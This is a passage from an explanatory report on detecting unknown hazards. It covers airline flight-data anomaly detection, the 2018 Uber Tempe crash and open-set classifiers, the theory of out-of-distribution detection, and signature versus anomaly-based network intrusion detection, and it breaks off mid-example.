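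At an airline with 1,000 flights a day, experts would have to review 10 flights a day at a setting of 1%, or 100 at a setting of 10%. At 15 minutes per flight, that would take 2.5 or 25 hours a day. Level 3 exceedances would add about 29 flights a day, but those alarms are quicker to check because each one identifies the event. An anomaly score doesn't show why a flight was flagged, so the expert has to search the readings for the reason. Li built a chart that colours the most unusual readings, and the pilots' answers suggest it made reviewing easier and faster.

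This effort can still be worthwhile, because the limits alone would probably never have flagged the fast approach or the missing autopilot. Once experts recognise a new hazard, the airline can often add a limit for it and catch later cases easily. It makes sense to keep the list of limits and use anomaly detection to find what is missing from it.

Later researchers have tried to make the flagged flights more useful. *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* favours a version of the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the data are packed around a flight with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. The study found that this method produced fewer false positives and needed less tuning than the others it tested. NASA (2023) has applied anomaly detection to live radar tracks of planes approaching 30 major US airports. A neural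 network trained on past tracks reconstructs each new one, and the system flags the flight if the error is large. One flagged flight had made an unusually short turn onto its final approach.

### Faults that leave the readings looking normal

All these methods depend on a hazard making the data unusual in some way. *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) defines "unknown unknowns" as changes in a system's dynamics, the rules by which its state changes over time, that leave the data looking normal and so are not out-of-distribution (OOD). This definition is narrower than the usual one, which *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023) used.

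Suppose a drone receives a random command every second to move up or down, and responds one second later. A fault then increases the delay to two seconds. In any given second, the drone is still equally likely to be moving up or down, whatever the current command, so a detector that examines each second separately misses the fault. But a controller designed for a one-second delay may overcorrect and crash the drone.

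A detector that compares longer stretches of data could find the delay, because the drone's movements no longer match the commands of one second earlier. So whether a fault "looks normal" depends partly on how much data the detector analyzes at once. The distinction still matters in practice, because engineers use OOD detection as a safeguard in autonomous systems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews how it can support the case that such a system is safe.

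Banerjee and Gupta found that in most existing datasets for anomaly detection, the anomalies have a different distribution from the normal data. Good results on these datasets are therefore little evidence that a detector can catch faults like the drone's delay. They built eight benchmarks in which the training data contain OOD anomalies but no changes in dynamics, while the test data contain both. To do well, a detector must find a kind of fault that was absent from its training data and lacks the usual signs of an anomaly.

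### How a useless detector can get a perfect score

The researchers also found that the best published results for anomaly detection in sensor data often depend on two questionable practices. One is point adjustment, which counts every step of a fault as detected if the detector flags any of them. The other is threshold leakage, which means choosing the threshold using the test data and their labels.

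Here is an invented series of ten steps, with a fault from step 4 to step 8.

| Step | Fault? | Score | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.5, point-adjusted | Flagged at 0.65, point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.2 | | | |
| 2 | No | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | |
| 3 | No | 0.1 | | | |
| 4 | Yes | 0.3 | | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | 0.2 | | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | 0.1 | | Yes | Yes |
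| 8 | Yes | 0.3 | | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | No | 0.4 | | | |
| 10 | No | 0.2 | | | |

With a threshold of 0.5, chosen before the test, the detector flags one of the five faulty steps and one of the five normal ones. Recall and the false-positive rate are both 20%, which is no better than guessing. Point adjustment raises recall to 100%, because the detector happened to flag step 6. The evaluators then notice that the false alarm at step 2 scored only 0.6, so they raise the threshold to 0.65. The false-positive rate falls to zero and the result is perfect, although the detector's scores have not changed. In real use, nobody would have the labels needed to make either change.

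Point adjustment has a sensible rationale, since an operator may need only one alarm per fault, but it gives random guessing high scores when faults are long. A detector that flags 5% of steps at random has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one step of a 100-step fault, and point adjustment then counts all 100 steps as detected. Banerjee and Gupta found that with both practices, even simple methods with no training can match or beat trained detectors. Without these practices, existing detectors did much worse on the eight benchmarks.

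The researchers' own method, SPIE-AD, recovers a model of the system's dynamics from data and checks whether the system's behaviour conforms to it. The model is sparse, meaning that it uses as few terms as possible. For the drone, the recovered model might be:

movement now = command one second ago

After the fault, this equation would predict the wrong movement about half the time, even though every reading is ordinary. The method therefore tests how readings relate over time rather than how rare they are.

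SPIE-AD beat the other methods on all eight benchmarks and on six other datasets from real systems, without point adjustment or threshold leakage. Banerjee and Gupta designed both the method and the eight benchmarks, so the results on the other six datasets are probably better evidence that the method works.

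## The 2018 Tempe crash and classifiers that can answer "none of these"

An airline can have an expert review an unusual flight the next morning, but a self-driving car has only seconds to work out what is ahead. Its software does this partly by sorting objects into categories such as vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

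### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the sequence of events almost moment by moment.

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. Its software used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Once the software had labelled an object, it predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of that label. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane.

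However, whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated the object as new. Unknown objects were labeled "other", a label with no goal attached, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
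| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Herzberg was walking across the road throughout, but the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible.

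Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough. Uber had not designed the software to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it would not have assigned a goal to a pedestrian there either. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian from one moment to the next.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

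The operator's job was to watch the road and intervene when needed. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber, which had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier and rarely reviewed video of the remaining operator. The NTSB noted that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and get worse as failures become rarer.

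Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks, so this hazard was not an unknown unknown. Operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare for them. But Uber had not built that knowledge into the software. The failure occurred mainly at the third of the four points where a monitor can lose a hazard, because the sensors observed Herzberg throughout but the software treated her as something harmless.

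### Why softmax always picks a known label

Uber's software had the label "other", which an ordinary classifier lacks. The softmax step in an ordinary classifier makes it choose among the labels it has, which is why the bulging tank was labeled "nothing to report".

Suppose a simpler classifier can label an object only as a vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and gives one object raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into shares of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

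Now suppose a fallen tree gets raw scores of −7, −9 and −10, because it looks like none of the three. Each score is 10 lower than before, so each exponential in the softmax formula is multiplied by exp(−10). Their total is too, so the factor cancels out and the shares are again 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Softmax uses only the differences between the raw scores, so the shares show which known label fits best but not how well it fits.

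Requiring a minimum share, such as 70%, would not reject the tree. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) points to the more extreme problem of "fooling" images that researchers had generated, which networks label with near certainty although people cannot recognise them as anything in particular.

### Open-space risk

A classifier can also go wrong by extending a label far beyond its training data. For example, one might separate bicycles from vehicles by length alone. If its training vehicles are 3 to 6 metres long and its bicycles are all under 2 metres, it might label everything longer than 2.5 metres a vehicle, including a 30-metre tree.

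In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues named this danger open-space risk. As Bendale and Boult summarise it, this is the risk of labelling data that are far from any known training example. It can be written as a ratio:

open-space risk = size of the labelled region that is far from training examples ÷ size of the whole labelled region

Suppose lengths can go up to 100 metres, and "far" means more than 1 metre from any training vehicle. The classifier labels everything from 2.5 to 100 metres long a "vehicle", a range of 97.5 metres. The part of that range above 7 metres is far from any training vehicle and spans 93 metres, so the risk is 93 ÷ 97.5, or about 0.95. A classifier that stops using the label at 7 metres has a risk of zero.

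A classifier can reduce this risk by rejecting nearly everything, so Scheirer and colleagues proposed minimising it together with the errors on known examples. Their definition does not specify how to measure distance or which properties to use. Comparing images pixel by pixel would work poorly, since two photographs of the same bicycle can differ in almost every pixel.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult measure distance using the network's raw scores. They treat an image's full list of scores, called its activation vector, as a description of the image. A photograph of a great white shark also gets high scores for other sharks and whales, and very low scores for baseballs. A fooling image may get a high shark score without the rest of this pattern.

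Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax in a network that is already trained:

1. For each label, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these images is from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances. The researchers used the 20 largest for each label.
3. For a new image, take the labels with the highest scores (ten in the researchers' tests) and measure the image's distance from the average for each. Use the Weibull curve to convert each distance into a probability that the image is an outlier: 1 − exp(−((distance − shift) ÷ scale)^shape). The shift, scale and shape come from step 2.
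4. Lower each of these scores according to its outlier probability, with less correction further down the ranking. Add up the amounts removed and use the total as the score of a new label, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" has the largest share, or if the largest share is below a threshold.

The object with raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 can serve as an example, with only the top score, for vehicle, corrected for simplicity. If the object's distance exceeds the shift by 3, and the scale and shape are both 2, then the outlier probability is 1 − exp(−2.25), or about 0.9. OpenMax therefore moves 90% of the vehicle score, 2.7, to "unknown". The scores become 0.3 for vehicle, 1 for bicycle, 0 for pedestrian and 2.7 for unknown, which give shares of 6.8%, 13.6%, 5.0% and 74.6%. Softmax alone would have given vehicle 84.4%, but OpenMax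 rejects the object because "unknown" has the largest share.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 photographs from 1,000 known categories, 15,000 from unknown categories and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more of these images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the same network with no way to reject anything. It did well on fooling images but often accepted images from unknown categories that closely resembled known ones, such as a new kind of shark. The researchers needed some unknown images to tune the method, and they acknowledge that experiments can't tune a threshold for all unknown unknowns.

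### Better classifiers are better at rejecting

Researchers then proposed many other methods and reported that most of them beat a simple threshold on the largest softmax share. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested whether the simple method had done worse only because it was used with weak classifiers. They trained networks on some categories from standard image collections and held back others as unknowns. A network's accuracy on the known categories correlated at 0.95 with its AUROC for telling known from unknown.

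They then improved the classifier by training it longer and on more varied images, and used its largest raw score, or logit, in place of the largest share. In the invented example, a threshold of zero on the largest logit would accept the object that scored 3 and reject the tree that scored −7, although softmax gives them identical shares. This simple method set new records on four of six standard tests and did about as well as the best complex method.

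Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. When a perfectly calibrated classifier is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. More accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, so their low confidence is a more reliable warning. But calibration is defined on known categories, so it makes good rejection likely but not certain. In larger tests across many types of network, the correlation fell to 0.88 when the unknown categories resembled the known ones and to 0.63 when they did not.

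A classifier that is accurate on known classes can identify fewer of them correctly when it must also reject unknown ones. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), which covers recognising individual cattle by their noses, reports that two models picked the right animal more than 99% of the time when every animal was already in the database. When strangers could appear and the models could accept only one in 1,000 of them, they correctly identified 93.6% and 96.1% of the known animals. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use an "oracle" threshold, which a farmer would not have.

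Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have no short fixed list of labels, but unusual images still cause them trouble. In *OODBench* (2026), an older open model, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, was 81% accurate on ordinary images but only 59% to 63% accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, where guessing would score 50%. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) covers 37 models and seven kinds of unfamiliar concept. On one of its two measures, average recognition ranged from 25% for textures and fine distinctions to 69% for synthetic or fictional things. On that measure, models released in 2025 beat those from 2021 on all seven kinds, but scored only one percentage point higher overall than the 2024 models. Both benchmarks test whether a model recognises unusual things, and a model that fails to recognise them could still flag them as unfamiliar.

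### Why no detector can handle every unknown

Some of the remaining errors are not due to weak models. Fang, Li and Liu proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that OOD detection is impossible to learn under some conditions, extending work they had published with colleagues in 2022. To count as learnable, the problem must have a method that gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate as it sees more examples of known data, for every combination of known and unknown data that the problem allows.

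One obstacle is that the features of known and unknown objects can overlap. Suppose known objects are spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres in height, and half of all objects a car meets are unknown. In town A the unknown objects are all between 1 and 1.5 metres tall, and in town B they are all between 1.5 and 2 metres. The best rule in town A is to reject everything under 1.5 metres. This wrongly rejects half the known objects but catches all the unknown ones, so the error rate is 25%. In town B, the same rule wrongly rejects half the known objects and misses every unknown one, so the error rate is 75%.

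The training data are the same in both towns because they contain only known objects. Any rule based on height has an average error rate of 50% across the two towns, no matter how many known objects the training data include, so no method can get close to 25% in both.

Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable on narrower problems. In one such case, known and unknown data must not overlap, the number of possible inputs must be finite, and the method must have a rich enough set of rules to choose from. In practice, engineers have to assume something about the unknowns, such as that they will look quite different from anything known.

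Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic", given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where harder cases may need more. Several negative results become positive under the second definition, but it would not help with the two towns, where extra data make no difference.

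### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a related argument about the detectors used in practice. Some detectors measure whether the network's features, the internal values from which it computes its raw scores, are far from those of the training data. Others measure how unsure the network is about which known label to choose. Neither measurement establishes whether an input comes from a different distribution, which is what an engineer wants to know.

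For example, the researchers trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which caught the odd mix of speed and power in the landing example, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

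Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is new. A network can give an uncertain prediction for a photograph of several familiar objects, and a confident one for something absent from its training data. Across 14 models, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of known images also accepted over 60% of unknown ones on average.

Li and colleagues also tested the obvious remedies. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but it failed to do so for hamsters, which are more like porcupines. Larger models did better, but even with one trained on internet-scale data, no detector using its features could get its error down to 5%.

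Modelling the known data directly, as in anomaly detection, also has a problem, because two equally unusual readings can differ greatly in how likely they are to be unknown. Suppose known readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown readings one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the known data, readings of 2 and −2 are equally unusual. But a reading of 2 is 7.4 times as likely to come from the unknown curve as from the known one, while for −2 the ratio is only 0.0025. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend this likelihood ratio as the principled test, but calculating it requires a model of the unknown data.

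*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues and mostly supports them. In 19 test settings, a simple classifier given labelled examples of the unknown data separated it from the known data with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector trained only on known data matched this performance. The information needed to separate the two was present, but those detectors had no way to identify which part of it mattered.

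Balachandran adds that some apparent failures are faults in the test. One detector for office documents scored an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, at flagging memos as unfamiliar. But the training data contained memos, so the detector had correctly treated them as familiar. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911.

That 0.911 is also a reason not to dismiss these detectors. Li and colleagues show that they have blind spots which are hard to predict from known data, but concede that training on many categories generally helps. A detector that measures the wrong thing can still be useful when that thing usually accompanies what it is meant to detect, as it does for far OOD inputs, but its failure to flag an input is weak evidence that the input is safe.

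### What would have stopped the car

Uber's software already had a "none of these" label, "other", but applying it to Herzberg did not protect her. Each time the software labelled her "other", it predicted that she would stay where she was. A better open-set classifier might have used that label more consistently, but the software would then have predicted more consistently that she was standing still in the next lane.

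Rejecting the input would have helped only if the car had then acted cautiously, such as by slowing down. Bendale and Boult let the system's designer decide what to do with rejected inputs. They suggest asking a person to label them or using another kind of sensor, but a car five seconds from a crash has no time to wait for a person's label.

A rule to avoid any solid object would have helped more, depending on when it applied. The software had a weak version of this rule, since it treated an "other" object as an obstacle if it was directly in the car's path. Herzberg entered the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 90 feet away. The car needed about 135 feet to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, but about 70 feet at the full braking force that police measured for this car and road. Immediate full braking for any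 object in the lane might have stopped the car just before it hit her, and would at least have made the impact much slower.

Her movement gave an earlier warning. The NTSB places her about 10 feet from the median at 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the lane next to the car's, about 20 feet from the median. She had walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, so at the same speed she would walk about 23 feet in the remaining 3.9 seconds. The car's lane was between 13.6 and 27.2 feet ahead of her, so continuing in a straight line would put her in front of the car just as it arrived. The car was still 243 feet away, with ample room to stop. This calculation is rough and real sensor readings are noisier, but it doesn't require labeling her as any kind of object.

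After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber also made the software allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. It also labelled Herzberg correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

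The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have helped too, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. It also relies on recognising pedestrians, so the simulations are better evidence for having an independent backup than for ignoring labels.

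A car that brakes for every object could stop suddenly in traffic because of a drifting plastic bag or a false radar echo. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Labels also provide information that movement doesn't. A child standing at the kerb and a mailbox are both stationary, but only the child may run into the road. It therefore makes sense for a car to use labels to add caution, while still braking for anything on a collision course, whatever its label.

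## Network intrusion detection: known signatures and unusual behaviour

An intruder on a computer network usually tries to avoid detection, and can switch to a method nobody has seen before. Security staff have therefore long used two kinds of monitor, one that looks for known attacks and one that looks for unusual behaviour.

### Signatures and profiles

Signature detection, also called misuse detection, compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. A signature might be a piece of text a malicious program sends, or the name of a server it contacts. The detector makes a closed-world assumption: it treats anything that matches no signature as normal, and so classifies new kinds of attack as normal too.

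Anomaly detection reverses this: anything that doesn't look normal counts as suspicious.

Dorothy Denning set out this approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally. Someone with a stolen password may log in at odd hours, for example, and a virus may rewrite program files unusually often. Her model uses a computer's logs to build a statistical profile of each user. One of its tests flags a value that lies too many standard deviations from the user's average.

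Suppose an accountant opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the monitor flags any day with more than 80 files, which is four standard deviations above average. A thief who has the accountant's password and copies 300 files in a day will set off the alarm. Signatures would probably miss this, because opening a file with a valid password is not in itself an attack. But a thief who copies 20 files a day will stay under the limit. So will a known malicious program that sends one short message a day, though a signature could catch it immediately.

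Signatures sometimes catch threats they weren't written for. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) describes a rule for Zeus, a malicious program that finds its controllers by trying many computer-generated domain names. The rule looks for names with that structure, and although nobody had updated it since 2014, it caught a different infection that used a similar technique. But signatures can't be relied on to do this. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reports that in tests for DARPA, the US military's research agency, signature detectors' recall fell sharply on attacks that were new to them.

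### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and connections, and 10 of them are attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9 of the attacks and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless events.

share of alarms that are real = (attacks × recall) ÷ (attacks × recall + harmless events × false-positive rate)

If a detector catches 9 of 10 attacks a day but also flags 1% of about a million harmless events, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, it could raise only 9 false ones a day, which requires a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million, roughly 1,100 times lower. Better recall would make little difference, because catching all 10 attacks would add only one real alarm a day. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about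 9,000 false alarms.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson applied the idea to a small site with 1,000,000 log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting 10 entries. Even if a detector caught every intrusive entry, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. In the few published tests, the false-positive rates of anomaly detectors were at least ten times higher than this, while the best signature detector came close to it.

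Axelsson expected security staff to stop trusting a detector if half its alarms were false, but had to rely on research from power stations and factories. Later experiments in computer security suggest the same. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes one by Dutt and colleagues, in which one group practised on alarms that were real 52% of the time and another on alarms that were real 12% of the time. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had practised on mostly false alarms caught fewer of the real threats and mistook more false alarms for real ones.

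In practice, far fewer than 12% of alarms are real attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the alerts at a working security operations centre, where analysts review them and investigate the suspicious ones (*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, 2024). According to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), the centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were true attacks. That is roughly 2 to 13 a day.

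### Sommer and Paxson's argument

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors that learned from network traffic, but few organisations used them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why by comparing intrusion detection with tasks where machine learning had succeeded, such as recommending products and filtering spam.

Intrusion detection differs from product recommendation partly in how much harm errors do. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

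Another difficulty is that unusual traffic is not necessarily an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. Whether it counts as one can depend on local policy, since a university may allow file-sharing that a bank forbids.

The volume of normal traffic and the mix of programs that produce it can also change greatly within hours, so a detector must either flag many harmless changes or treat such a wide range of traffic as normal that attacks fall within it.

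Finally, researchers had poor data for testing. Network traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely share it, and many studies relied on simulated traffic from the late 1990s.

More generally, machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic, so it works well only if its examples cover nearly everything normal. Relying on that coverage is also a closed-world assumption, but about normal activity instead of attacks.

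Sommer and Paxson still saw a role for machine learning. Lecture slides from Stanford that draw on their paper recommend giving a detector a narrower task and favouring classification over outlier detection. The slides also suggest using machine learning to discover which features matter, then building ordinary detectors from them.

### Tests on attacks left out of training

Two studies from 2026 show how far these reasons still apply. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used a corrected version of a public dataset of network traffic recorded over five days in 2017. Each record describes one connection (a "flow") with 82 numbers, such as its duration. Zaro sorted the attacks into six families, left one family at a time out of the training data, and tested whether detectors could catch it. Zaro set each detector's threshold to allow a false-positive rate of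 about 1% and repeated the experiment with five random samples of the data.

Four classifiers trained on harmless traffic and known attacks detected at least 99.9% of flows from the attack families they had seen. For unseen families, the average share of attack flows they detected fell to 76% for a random forest and 40% for XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and to 26% and 23% for two neural networks.

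Zaro also tested two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic. An isolation forest treats a flow as unusual if a few random splits of the data are enough to separate it from the rest. An autoencoder works like the network NASA applied to radar tracks, flagging flows that it reconstructs badly.

| Attack family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
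| Flooding a server (denial of service) | 99% | 98% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Flooding a server from many machines | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Scanning for open services | 48% | 10% | 61% | 18% |
| Guessing passwords | 57% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Infected machines under remote control | 94% | 21% | 2% | 5% |
| Attacks on websites | 59% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 76% | 40% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

The averages probably overstate the classifiers' performance, because the two kinds of flooding resemble each other, and when Zaro left one out of the training data, the other was still there. Without those two rows, the random forest's average falls to 65% and XGBoost's to 11%. The last two families have only 221 and 32 test flows per run, so their figures are unreliable.

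In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) report much better results on a dataset of about 1.8 million flows. Their neural network, CLAD, represents each flow as a point on a sphere. Training pulls harmless flows together around a centre and pushes known attacks away from it. CLAD then flags a new flow as suspicious if its point is far from the centre. The method therefore learns from known attacks but doesn't require new ones to resemble them.

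CLAD was tested on two kinds of attack left out of its training: SQL injection, which sends unauthorised commands to a database through a website, and Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software. When set to catch 95% of these attacks, CLAD wrongly flagged an average of 0.5% of harmless traffic. Seven anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic wrongly flagged 12% to 38% at the same detection rate.

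This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on only two attacks. An ordinary neural network did nearly as well as CLAD on SQL injection, with a false-positive rate of 0.6% against 0.3%, probably because its training data included other attacks on websites. It failed on Heartbleed, where it would have had to flag 99% of harmless traffic to catch the attack. But one of the anomaly detectors beat CLAD on Heartbleed, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Heartbleed is also very rare in this kind of data, and Zaro excluded it because only 11 flows were available.

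Both studies also tried open-set recognition. Zaro retrained the two tree-based classifiers to identify the attack family, and flagged a flow as suspicious if the classifier was not confident that it was harmless. This raised XGBoost's average recall on unseen families from 40% to 53% but lowered the random forest's from 76% to 67%. Wilkie and colleagues extended CLAD to recognise each known class separately. The extended version separated known from unknown traffic with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult developed for photographs.

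### Do the reasons from 2010 still hold?

False alarms are still a serious obstacle. With a million harmless events a day, CLAD's false alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 5,300 false alarms, over 500 times the number that was tolerable in the earlier example.

Zaro's results also show the semantic gap. The autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.90 on unseen attack families but caught under 5% of their flows. Most attacks were more unusual than most harmless traffic, but less unusual than the strangest 1% of it. To keep false alarms manageable for analysts, the alarm threshold has to sit above nearly all harmless traffic, so it misses most of these attacks.

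Signatures have a semantic gap as well. At the security centre that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied, 49% of alerts were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. Teuwen and Zambon give the example of a rule that flags programs identifying themselves by the default name of a common software library. Some malicious programs use that name, but so do many harmless ones. Still, a signature alert shows what it matched. Staff can also fix or switch off one noisy rule without affecting the others, whereas an anomaly detector often has a single threshold for everything.

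Normal traffic varied enough within five days to increase false alarms. When Zaro trained three of the classifiers on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic, their false-positive rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. At a million events a day, that is 4,000 to 6,000 extra false alarms. The random forest's detection rate also depended on the choice of training data. It caught more than 80% of unseen scans in two of the five runs but only 23% to 26% in the other three, and someone who had trained it only once could not have known which result to expect.

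Test data have improved, but not enough. Zaro needed a corrected dataset because the original contained labelling errors, and still had to remove about 385,000 flows, nearly all exact duplicates. The traffic is also nine years old. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), which is about monitoring individual computers, notes that evaluations of learned detectors often don't reflect working conditions in companies, and that rules still dominate in practice.

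The results generally support Sommer and Paxson's preference for classification, since models trained on some attacks were usually better at detecting new ones than models trained on none. But the isolation forest detected more of the unseen scans than any classifier, which is a reason to run both kinds of detector.

### Turning an anomaly into a signature

Researchers proposed combining the two approaches as early as 1988, according to Axelsson. An anomaly often leads to a new signature. Suppose an anomaly detector flags an office computer that contacts an unfamiliar server every ten minutes all night. An analyst investigates and finds a malicious program. The analyst looks for something that distinguishes the program from harmless software, such as the server's name, and writes a rule to detect it. After checking the rule against past traffic for false alarms, the security centre can use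 it on every network it monitors.

As with the limits that airlines add for newly found hazards, the expensive investigation happens only once.

Teuwen and Zambon show why a security centre needs both new and old detection rules. They studied 390 days of data from two customers of a commercial centre, covering about 290,000 rules, 30 million alerts and 42 confirmed incidents. Only rules less than a week old caught 4 of the incidents, and only rules not updated for more than two years caught another 10. The centre believes, from its dealings with customers, that it missed no incidents, but customers can't report intrusions they haven't noticed.

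A new rule also must not be too narrow or too broad. An attacker can easily change a server's name, so a rule that names one server may soon stop working. More general rules can catch variations, but Teuwen and Zambon found that they create significantly more unnecessary work for analysts.

Writing a rule is useful only if the same thing happens again. *SherAgent* (2026) examined 596 alerts that needed investigation at a working security centre and found that over half had never occurred before, so analysts had no earlier case to help interpret them. A later section discusses this problem for the security alerts at OpenAI in 2026.

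Centres can also combine weak signals before involving an analyst. In risk-based alerting, each suspicious event adds points to the score of a user or computer, and the analyst receives an alert only when the total is high enough. An odd login, a new program and a large upload may each be harmless, but all three on one computer within an hour are worth investigating. One centre reported that risk-based alerting raised the share of real threats among its alerts from 7% to 33%, according to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026).

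Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines alerts at a company with over 50,000 employees. The model identified all 592 known attacks with two false positives. It sorts alerts very well, but it can't detect an attack that triggers none of the underlying detectors.

### When "normal" changes

People change jobs and companies install new software, so an anomaly detector has to keep updating its model of normal behaviour. An attacker might exploit these updates to train the detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal, a risk Axelsson listed among the weaknesses of anomaly detection.

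Suppose the accountant's monitor now updates its average every day and flags any day with more than 1.5 times that average:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × today's count

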